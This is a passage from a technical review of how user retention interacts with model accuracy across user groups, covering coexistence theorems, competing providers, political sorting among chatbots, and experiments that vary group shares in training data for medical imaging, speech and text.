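In the main simulated example, the average features are $(2, 5)$ for A and $(-0.5, 2)$ for B, with variances of 5 and 3. Both arrival rates start at 0.5. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.46, although Shashidhar and colleagues report 0.35. Both groups stayed when A made up a quarter of potential users, but B disappeared when A made up half. The "niche" group therefore doesn't need to be a minority to be driven out.

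At the start of the second case, the system is 94% accurate on A and 46% accurate on B. The surrogate loss is part of the problem. If the system minimised errors exactly and both groups were at their ceilings, it would be about 87% accurate on A and 57% on B. Both accuracies are above half, so both groups would stay.

In this example the groups coexist stably under exact minimisation, which Theorem 1 rules out for groups that can keep outgrowing each other. The larger group remains better off but has no more potential users to gain, whereas the earlier examples relied on a training flaw that made the larger group worse off. Using the surrogate loss prevents coexistence in this example, although it made coexistence possible in the spam filter.

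Such coexistence guarantees very little accuracy for the worst-served group, because the groups can coexist even when that accuracy is only 57%. It also survives only small shocks. If A ever made up more than about 62% of visits, the exact minimiser's accuracy on B would fall below half, and B would start to leave.

Early growth can also wrongly suggest that both groups will stay. In another simulation, both arrival rates rose at first, to about 0.60 for A and 0.51 for B. But A's higher rate lowered the threshold from 0.53 to 0.49, below A's 50% share of potential users, and B then disappeared.

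### Listeners on a music platform

Shashidhar and colleagues also used about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform. They counted a listener as having left after 30 days without an interaction. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. Listeners who left tended to click on items further down the list of recommendations.

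This is more direct evidence than the surveys of voice-assistant users, because it records what people did on one service. But it doesn't show that poor recommendations caused the departures. People with unusual tastes may be more likely to try other platforms anyway.

The researchers then fitted their model to the listeners' data and simulated 100,000 steps. The fitted values met the conditions of Theorem 4.2, and the niche group disappeared from the simulation. This is the model's prediction for listeners with these features. The real platform still had niche listeners, and the logs don't show whether their numbers were falling towards zero. In further simulations, equalising the two groups' error rates reduced the bias.

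### When users can go elsewhere

Dean and colleagues model groups of fixed size that divide their time among services, and suggest representing the choice to use no service as an extra service that never learns.

Adding this option to the squared-loss example makes coexistence stable. Suppose the groups are equally large and using nothing has a loss of 2. With everyone on the service, the best model gives both groups a loss of 1, so nobody wants to leave. If some of B leaves and A makes up 60% of current users, B's loss rises to 1.44. This is still below 2, so B's members return. They stay away only if A's share of current users exceeds 71%, where B's loss reaches 2. With retention $e^{-R}$ and no limit on growth, the same even split collapsed within a few rounds.

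With several learning services, an arrangement where each group uses only one is stable if every group strictly prefers the service it uses, but it can still be a bad outcome.

Suppose there are two services and three groups, which need the values 0, 1 and 5. The first two groups each make up 45% of the population and the third makes up 10%. In the best arrangement, the first two share a service at 0.5 and the third has its own, for an average loss of 0.225. But the services may instead settle at 0 and 1.73, with the second and third groups sharing the one at 1.73. The third group then has a loss of 10.7, and the average is 1.31. Nobody switches, because the other service would be worse for every group.

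More services usually help. Dean and colleagues prove that if a service is not giving every group on it the best possible model for that group, splitting the service into two identical halves and then slightly disturbing them leads to a lower total loss. In a simulation with 50 groups, total loss fell as services were added, although some groups ended up worse off.

Companies may also compete for users deliberately. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, assume that each user picks at random among the providers that predict correctly for them. With two providers, the first one's market share is

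$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_1 + \delta_{12}),$$

where $a_1$ is its accuracy and $\delta_{12}$ is the fraction of users whom only it predicts correctly. These users count twice, which gives a provider a reason to serve people whom its competitor fails.

In the recogniser example, suppose 70% of potential users speak A and one company uses the model that is 97% accurate on A and 78% on B. If a second company uses the same model, each gets 45.7% of the market. If the second company instead uses the model that is 82% accurate on A and 94% on B, its overall accuracy is only 85.6%, but its market share rises to 46.8% if the two models make mistakes independently within each accent. Almost 99% of B's speakers then have at least one recogniser that works for them, up from 78%. The second company isn't using standard ERM, because it takes its competitor's mistakes into account.

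### Loyal users and narrow models

Providers that train only on their own users may become very poor at serving anyone else. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) call this the overspecialisation trap in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*. In their setup, each user has a favourite provider and chooses it with probability $\tau$, whatever its quality. Otherwise, the user chooses the provider with the lowest loss for them. Each provider updates its model after every user it serves.

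They prove that when $\tau$ is at least a half, there are markets in which one model could serve everyone well, but some provider still ends up with an arbitrarily high average loss over the whole population. Each provider fits its model to the people who favour it and learns nothing about the rest.

Loyal users are a kind of exogenous inflow, but each provider's loyal users come from its own niche, so they keep its training data narrow. The newcomers in Hashimoto and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, come from every group.

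Narang and colleagues tested this with census data on 38,221 people in Alabama. Five simulated providers predicted whether people had jobs, and a clustering algorithm assigned each person a favourite provider. One provider was about 60% accurate on the whole population, roughly 18 percentage points below a model trained on everyone.

The provider could escape by training on other providers' model predictions for people it didn't serve. This raised its accuracy to about 78%, and in a separate test 50 such predictions were enough. The method worked best when the provider knew which competitor each person preferred, but it still helped when some predictions came from the wrong competitor's model.

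The trap doesn't necessarily harm current users, since a narrow model may suit them very well. It matters to people who want to switch services, and to anyone who would need a new one if theirs closed.

### Political sorting among chatbots

Language models may separate in a similar way. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, use these results to ask what happens if each model then learns from its own audience.

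Users also sorted by politics in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), where 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning fact-checking bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose a right-leaning one.

Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair got feedback that was 90% Democratic and the other 90% Republican. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the two models gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. Some of this disagreement may be random variation, because the experiment had no pairs trained on the same mix of feedback. But the average difference was in the expected political direction in all 15 runs.

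They then simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models. Each model has a position $z$ on a political scale from −1 to 1 and moves towards the average feedback $\bar f$ from its current users:

$$z^{\text{next}} = z + \eta\,(\bar f - z) - \lambda z.$$

The last term pulls the model back towards neutral. For a fixed audience, the model settles at $\frac{\eta}{\eta+\lambda}\bar f$. With the main settings, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, this is five-sixths of the way from neutral to the audience's average.

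Small initial differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The differences didn't grow when the models responded more weakly or the pull towards neutral was stronger. The human data were compatible with both outcomes, and nobody has yet tested whether people would choose between the models this training produced.

Sharing feedback among the models prevented most of the separation. In a smaller experiment with one run per condition, the two models gave different answers 31.9% of the time with separate feedback, but only 3.8% of the time when both used feedback from the whole population. However, the larger group then has more influence over the result, as with any shared model.

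### Viewers and creators

Groups can also affect each other directly, rather than through a shared model. On a video platform, viewers and creators depend on each other. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025) model both sides in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*. More sports fans give sports creators a larger audience, which attracts more creators. The best sports videos then improve, which attracts more fans.

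Each group moves towards a target size $\bar N_k$ that rises with what it gets from the platform, which is satisfaction $s_k$ for viewers and audience size for creators. For viewers,

$$N_k^{\text{next}} = (1-\eta)\,N_k + \eta\,\bar N_k(s_k).$$

The target doesn't depend on the group's current size, so a group that has disappeared can return if the platform would satisfy it. This is impossible under the replicator equation. The populations always settle if they react slowly enough, but where they settle may depend on where they start.

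The outcome depends on how the platform distributes attention. Suppose viewers currently get a value of 1.0 from comedy and 0.9 from science videos. With more creators, comedy could improve to 1.1 and science to 1.4. If the platform always recommends the category that is currently best, it shows only comedy, so science creators leave and viewers never get more than 1.1. Recommending both gives viewers slightly less value at first but lets science improve.

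Kiyohara and colleagues argue that spreading attention more evenly among creators also rules out outcomes with a few winners and many losers. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because it gives only a sufficient condition for stability, and an outcome that fails the condition may still be stable.

The researchers simulated how viewers and creators joined and left, using both artificial data and preferences estimated from KuaiRec, a dataset of 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos. With the artificial data, recommending the current best did worse in the long run than recommending at random. With the KuaiRec preferences, it did better than random and about as well as a policy that planned ahead. A blend of those last two policies did best.

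### Comparing the assumptions

| Model | What limits a group's growth? | Can users go elsewhere? | What is stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saig and Rosenfeld, exact minimisation | nothing specific to the group | not modelled | one group |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | its own ceiling | they can stay away | both groups or only one |
| Dean and colleagues | its fixed size | yes, to a service with lower loss | normally, each group on one service |
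| Einav and Rosenfeld | the fixed population | yes, to any provider that is accurate for them | usually, providers with different models |
| Narang and colleagues | the fixed population | yes, but loyalty limits switching | providers that fit their loyal users |
| Törnberg and colleagues | the fixed population | yes, to another chatbot | similar or politically distinct models |
| Kiyohara and colleagues | a target size that depends on satisfaction or audience | they can leave | a balanced or a lopsided platform |

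The right assumption depends partly on what a group is. People rarely change their accent to suit a speech recogniser, and each accent has a limited number of speakers. One accent group can reach its maximum size without taking members from another, so a ceiling for each group is realistic once the service is well established. While the service is still small, these ceilings may barely restrict growth, and for many rounds the groups' shares can change as Theorem 1 predicts.

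When the groups are styles of video that creators copy from each other, a creator who switches styles adds to one group and subtracts from the other. Only a shortage of creators can then stop the more successful style from taking over, so exclusion is a more realistic prediction for styles of video than for accents.

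## How a group's accuracy varies with its share of real training data

Two groups can coexist stably only if the difference in their accuracy, $F_A - F_B$, changes from positive to negative as A's share rises. The spam filter and the bird app behave this way by construction. Researchers have varied the shares of real groups in training data for medical images, speech and text, usually for reasons unrelated to user retention.

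Suppose accuracy on A rises by $a_A$ points when A's share of the training data rises by one point, and define $a_B$ in the same way for B. Every point of share that A gains is a point that B loses, so $F_A - F_B$ changes by

$$a_A + a_B.$$

At a stable mixture, this sum must be negative. One group's accuracy can still rise with its share of the training data, as long as the other group's accuracy falls by more as its own share rises. The difference must also change sign somewhere between the extremes.

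### When a group's own data helps most

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, trained classifiers on five datasets: everyday pictures, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied two groups' shares from 0% to 100%. They then described the loss of group $k$ with the formula

$$R_k \approx \sigma_k^2\,n_k^{-u_k} + \tau_k^2\,n^{-v_k} + \delta_k,$$

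where $n_k$ is the number of examples from the group and $n$ is the total. The first term depends on the group's own data, the second on everyone's, and the third is a loss that no amount of data removes.

In the picture dataset, the groups were animals and vehicles, and $u_k$ was 0.47 for animals, so raising their share from 10% to 50% roughly halves the error on them. For women in the income data, $u_k$ was only 0.018, so the same increase in share reduces the first term by about 3%. Under the formula, a group's own data can never raise its loss, so the formula can't describe a stable mixture even if the data contain one.

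In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead fitted straight lines, which can slope up or down. They trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, malignant skin lesions and toxic online comments. For each way of splitting the data into two groups, they varied one group's share of the training data across eleven values from 0% to 100%, keeping the total amount of data fixed, and fine-tuned a model nine times at each share. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases.

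The table gives some of their slopes as the change in $F_A - F_B$ when A's share of the fine-tuning data rises from 0% to 100%. A positive number means that, on average, each group benefits from its own data.

| Data | Groups | Change in the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | source of the images | +25.8 |
| Comments | whether they mention sexual orientation | +18.8 |
| Skin lesions | sex | +11.6 |
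| Chest X-rays | front or side view | +6.8 |
| Chest X-rays | sex | +0.8 |
| Chest X-rays | marital status | −0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | white or non-white | −0.6 |
| Skin lesions | random split | −2.0 |

The change was positive for 17 of the 19 real splits. The two exceptions, both in the table, are much smaller in magnitude than the −2.0 points for a random split, where the true effect should be zero, so they are not evidence of stable coexistence.

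Many of the positive effects are also small. Alloula and colleagues explain that the size of the effect depends on how differently a model represents the two groups internally. They prove that if, for each true label, the two groups have nearly the same representations, retraining the last layer on a different mix can't change a group's accuracy much more than it changes overall accuracy.

For ordinary accuracy, this also requires the groups to have the same proportion of positive cases. Suppose two groups look identical to the model, but 90% of A's cases are positive and 90% of B's are negative. The model always answers "positive" if trained mostly on A and "negative" if trained mostly on B. Its accuracy on an even mix of the two groups is 50% either way, but its accuracy on A falls from 90% to 10%. The result still holds for balanced accuracy, which the experiments used. This matters for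 services like the spam filter, where the two groups had opposite proportions of spam.

In another study of skin lesions, *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) found that models did best on each sex when trained on that sex alone. But accuracy was highest for younger patients whatever the age mix in training. If those patients were users who stayed in proportion to accuracy, the youngest group would come to dominate from any starting split.

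Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found similar one-sided gaps in chest X-ray models. They trained models on data from 0%, 50% or 100% women and measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. For a collapsed lung, models did better on men at every share in one dataset, and better on women in another. In most combinations of disease and dataset, the larger group was not consistently ahead. A gap of this kind also leads to exclusion, but which group is excluded depends on the data, not on which group starts with a majority.

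AUROC can miss changes that users would notice, because it doesn't depend on the threshold used to turn scores into decisions. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares models pretrained on natural and race-balanced data. The race gap in AUROC never changed significantly, but the gap in false positive rates changed significantly in 15 of 78 comparisons, growing in seven and shrinking in eight.

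The speech evidence is closer to the recogniser example, although it concerns sex rather than accent. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) raised the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Women's error rates generally fell and men's generally rose, though not steadily. On one test set, the gap between the sexes was smallest, at 0.06 points, when the training data contained no women at all. Equal accuracy at one mix is therefore weak evidence that the mix is balanced, let alone stable.

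### When everyone gains from pooling

Whether pooling helps a group depends on whether other groups' data add to its own data or replace them. In a simple case of the formula from Rolf and colleagues, a group's loss is $n_k^{-1/2} + n^{-1/2}$, where $n_k$ is the number of examples from the group and $n$ is the total. With only its own 1,000 examples, group A has a loss of 0.063. If group B adds another 1,000, A's loss falls to 0.054. But if the total stays at 1,000 and B supplies half, A's loss rises to 0.076.

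Both groups can gain from pooling their data while still competing for share. With 2,000 examples split 60/40, the larger group has a loss of 0.051 and the smaller one 0.058, so the larger group grows. The neural network trained on original and mirrored CIFAR-10 photos, with the total number of examples fixed, also did better with both groups but had no stable mixture.

Adding real data from one source doesn't always improve accuracy on another. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. Adding one hospital's patients to another's training data raised AUROC by 0.08 in one case and lowered it by 0.01 in another. Rolf and colleagues found a larger loss from added data with skin images. When they removed one study, whose 7,401 images were all benign, from the 16,965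 training images, AUROC on the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

The effect on the worst-served patients was even less predictable. When Shen and colleagues added data from the three most similar hospitals, worst-group accuracy rose from 58% to 83% at one hospital and fell from 75% to 50% at another. They suspect small samples caused some of this variation. They didn't hold the total amount of data fixed, so these results can't show whether a mixture of hospitals would be stable.

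A group with noisy labels can gain a lot from sharing a network with a group whose labels are cleaner. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for each colour had very different error, while a shared network did about equally well on both.

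This helps the green group but doesn't make coexistence stable. Colour has nothing to do with which digit an image shows, so a shared network should be about equally accurate on both colours at any mix, and nothing would then restore a disturbed split. In the bird app, by contrast, each group's mistakes fell mainly on its own common class.

### When other people's data works better

The closest real evidence for the shape of accuracy curve that stable coexistence needs comes from CT scans. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained models to outline organs using scans from only men, only women, only people under 50 or only people over 70. They tested each model on its own group and on the opposite one, and scored it by how well its outlines overlapped with the correct ones.

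The table shows how much each group's left-kidney score changed, as a percentage of the group's average score, when training used the other group's scans instead of its own. A positive sum means $F_A - F_B$ falls as A's share rises, as stability requires.

| Dataset | Changes in score | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| AMOS | women +1.25%, men −0.42% | +0.83 |
| AMOS | under 50 +1.04%, over 70 −0.25% | +0.79 |
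| TotalSegmentator | under 50 +1.65%, over 70 −1.67% | −0.02 |
| TotalSegmentator | women +2.45%, men −6.17% | −3.72 |

The three improvements of between 1% and 1.7% were statistically significant. Čevora and colleagues suggest that some groups' scans contain a wider variety of organ shapes, so the model would learn more from them. But coexistence can still be unstable even if men's data improves women's scores. In TotalSegmentator, training on women's data lowered men's scores much more than training on men's data raised women's.

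Across both datasets, four organs and the two ways of splitting patients, the sum was positive in 7 of 16 cases. That is about as many as would be expected by chance if the mix made no difference. The positive sums also don't show that the difference in scores changes sign. The experiment tested only the two extremes.

Alloula and colleagues also report a suggestive result from retraining only the last layer of their skin-lesion model. The difference in balanced accuracy between patients under and over 50 fell by 2.2 points across the full range of shares, while each group's own data lowered, on average, that group's loss of the kind used in training. In the spam filter, too, a group's loss improved while its errors increased.

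This may be because only 8% of the younger patients' lesions were malignant, compared with 27% of the older patients'. A model that trains mostly on younger patients may classify too few lesions as malignant, which lowers balanced accuracy by missing cancers even if it reduces the total number of errors. Retraining the whole network also eliminated the effect, and the difference instead rose by 9.8 points.

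At one hospital studied by Shen and colleagues, training on another hospital's data gave an AUROC 0.06 higher than training on its own. Only 1.9% of the first hospital's patients died, so its 1,500 training patients would include about 28 deaths, too few to learn much from. This result meets only one of the two conditions for stability, because the other hospital would also have to do better as the minority.

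A group's own data improved its accuracy in most of the splits that researchers measured across the full range. The opposite pattern appeared only for a few organs and with one way of training a skin-lesion model. None of these studies shows a stable crossing between naturally occurring groups. The MNIST network did have one, but Saig and Rosenfeld designed its groups and label noise to produce it.

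### Why training can neglect a small group

Part of the accuracy a group gains from a larger share of the training data may come from how long companies train their models. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) splits the training loss $L$ into a majority part $L_1$ and a minority part $L_0$. Both are divided by the total number of examples, so the minority part shrinks as the minority's share falls.

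Their main theorem assumes that the gradient and curvature of $L_0$ never exceed a small number $\tau$. It also assumes that $L_1$ has curvature of at least $\delta$ in every direction wherever its gradient is close to zero. If $\tau$ is small enough compared with $\delta$, and some smoothness conditions hold, each model where training on everyone can come to rest lies within

$$\frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

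of a model where training on the majority alone can come to rest. A minority that is small, or whose data vary little, makes $\tau$ smaller and brings the two models closer together.

A simple model therefore continues to serve the minority badly. If 3% of users need the value 1 and the rest need 0, the best single value under squared loss is 0.03. A large network can do better because small changes in its parameters can change its predictions on a few unusual images, but gradient descent may take a long time to find those changes. In an image task with a 3% minority, the parameters of the two models differed by only 0.6% of their overall size, yet getting from one to the other took an average of 469 passes through the data.

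Bachoc and colleagues also measured this delay on CIFAR-10 by removing images from one of its ten classes. The table shows how much longer the networks had to train for the small class to reach 90% training accuracy than for overall accuracy to reach 90%.

| Images in the small class | Share of data | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 450% | 292% | 145% |
| 500 | 1.1% | 275% | 164% | 90% |
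| 1,500 | 3.2% | 166% | 113% | 64% |
| 4,000 | 8.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The small group here is a single class of image, such as ships, rather than a group of users with many kinds of image. At 8.2% of the data, the class needed no extra time, but it was then almost as large as each of the other nine. A user group with 8% of the data could still face a delay if its needs differ from everyone else's.

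A company that stops training when overall accuracy looks good may therefore neglect its smallest user groups and make them leave sooner. Training longer could help these groups, but if the labels are noisy, it may lower overall accuracy on new data.

Longer training isn't always better for fairness either. Subramonian and colleagues calculated the test error of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They allowed two groups to differ in size, features, label noise and the relation between features and labels, and compared a shared model $h$ with separate models $h_A$ and $h_B$. The shared model amplifies bias if

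$$\frac{|R_B(h) - R_A(h)|}{|R_B(h_B) - R_A(h_A)|} > 1,$$

where $R_k$ is the expected test error on group $k$.

This can happen even when the groups are the same size. In one set of calculations with equal noise, sharing generally widened the gap when the model had more parameters than training examples, and narrowed the gap when the model had fewer. Strong regularisation or short training kept the ratio close to 1. With weaker regularisation or longer training, large models widened the gap further.

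This seems to conflict with Bachoc and colleagues' advice to train larger networks for longer. But the delays they describe are mainly in accuracy on the training data, while Subramonian and colleagues calculate error on new data. Memorising the minority's examples may not reduce that error.

Neither theory settles whether groups can coexist. The ratio uses absolute values, so it doesn't show which group does better, and a large gap at one split doesn't show how the gap changes with the shares. But the formulas for test error include each group's share, so researchers could use them to calculate the signed difference at every split and look for one where it changes from positive to negative.

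### A measurement that could settle it

A company with a deployed speech recogniser could test for stable coexistence directly:

1. Retrain the recogniser with accent A making up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the data, always with the same total. Repeat each run with several random samples.
2. Test every model on the same new recordings from each accent group, and plot both accuracies against A's share.
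3. Randomly assign users from both groups to some of these models, then record who stays and how many people they invite.

The company should use its normal procedure for tuning and early stopping at every share, because those choices can determine whether a stable mixture exists. The total can't exceed the data available from the smaller group, so the company may have to record more speakers of accent B.

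Random assignment matters because people leave for many reasons, which couldn't be distinguished in the music-platform logs. Recording who stays measures actual behaviour, whereas the autocomplete study measured only stated intentions.

Suppose A keeps 91% of its users and B keeps 89% when the model trains on 40% A, and the reverse holds at 60% A. If the groups also recruit at equal rates, a stable mixture lies between those two shares. The company needs a large sample to detect a two-point difference like this. With 10,000 users in each group under each model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so a two-point difference would be clear but a half-point one would not.

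Holding the total amount of training data fixed isolates the effect of the mix, but a service that loses users also loses data. The company could repeat the training runs with some of B's recordings removed and not replaced, to measure how much worse the model gets for the users who remain.

The most direct test would be for the company to start separate regional versions of the service with different splits between user groups, retrain each version only on its own users, and see whether the splits converge. It would have to exclude newcomers who would have joined however well the recogniser worked, because a steady inflow of them can make the splits converge even when the mixture itself is unstable.
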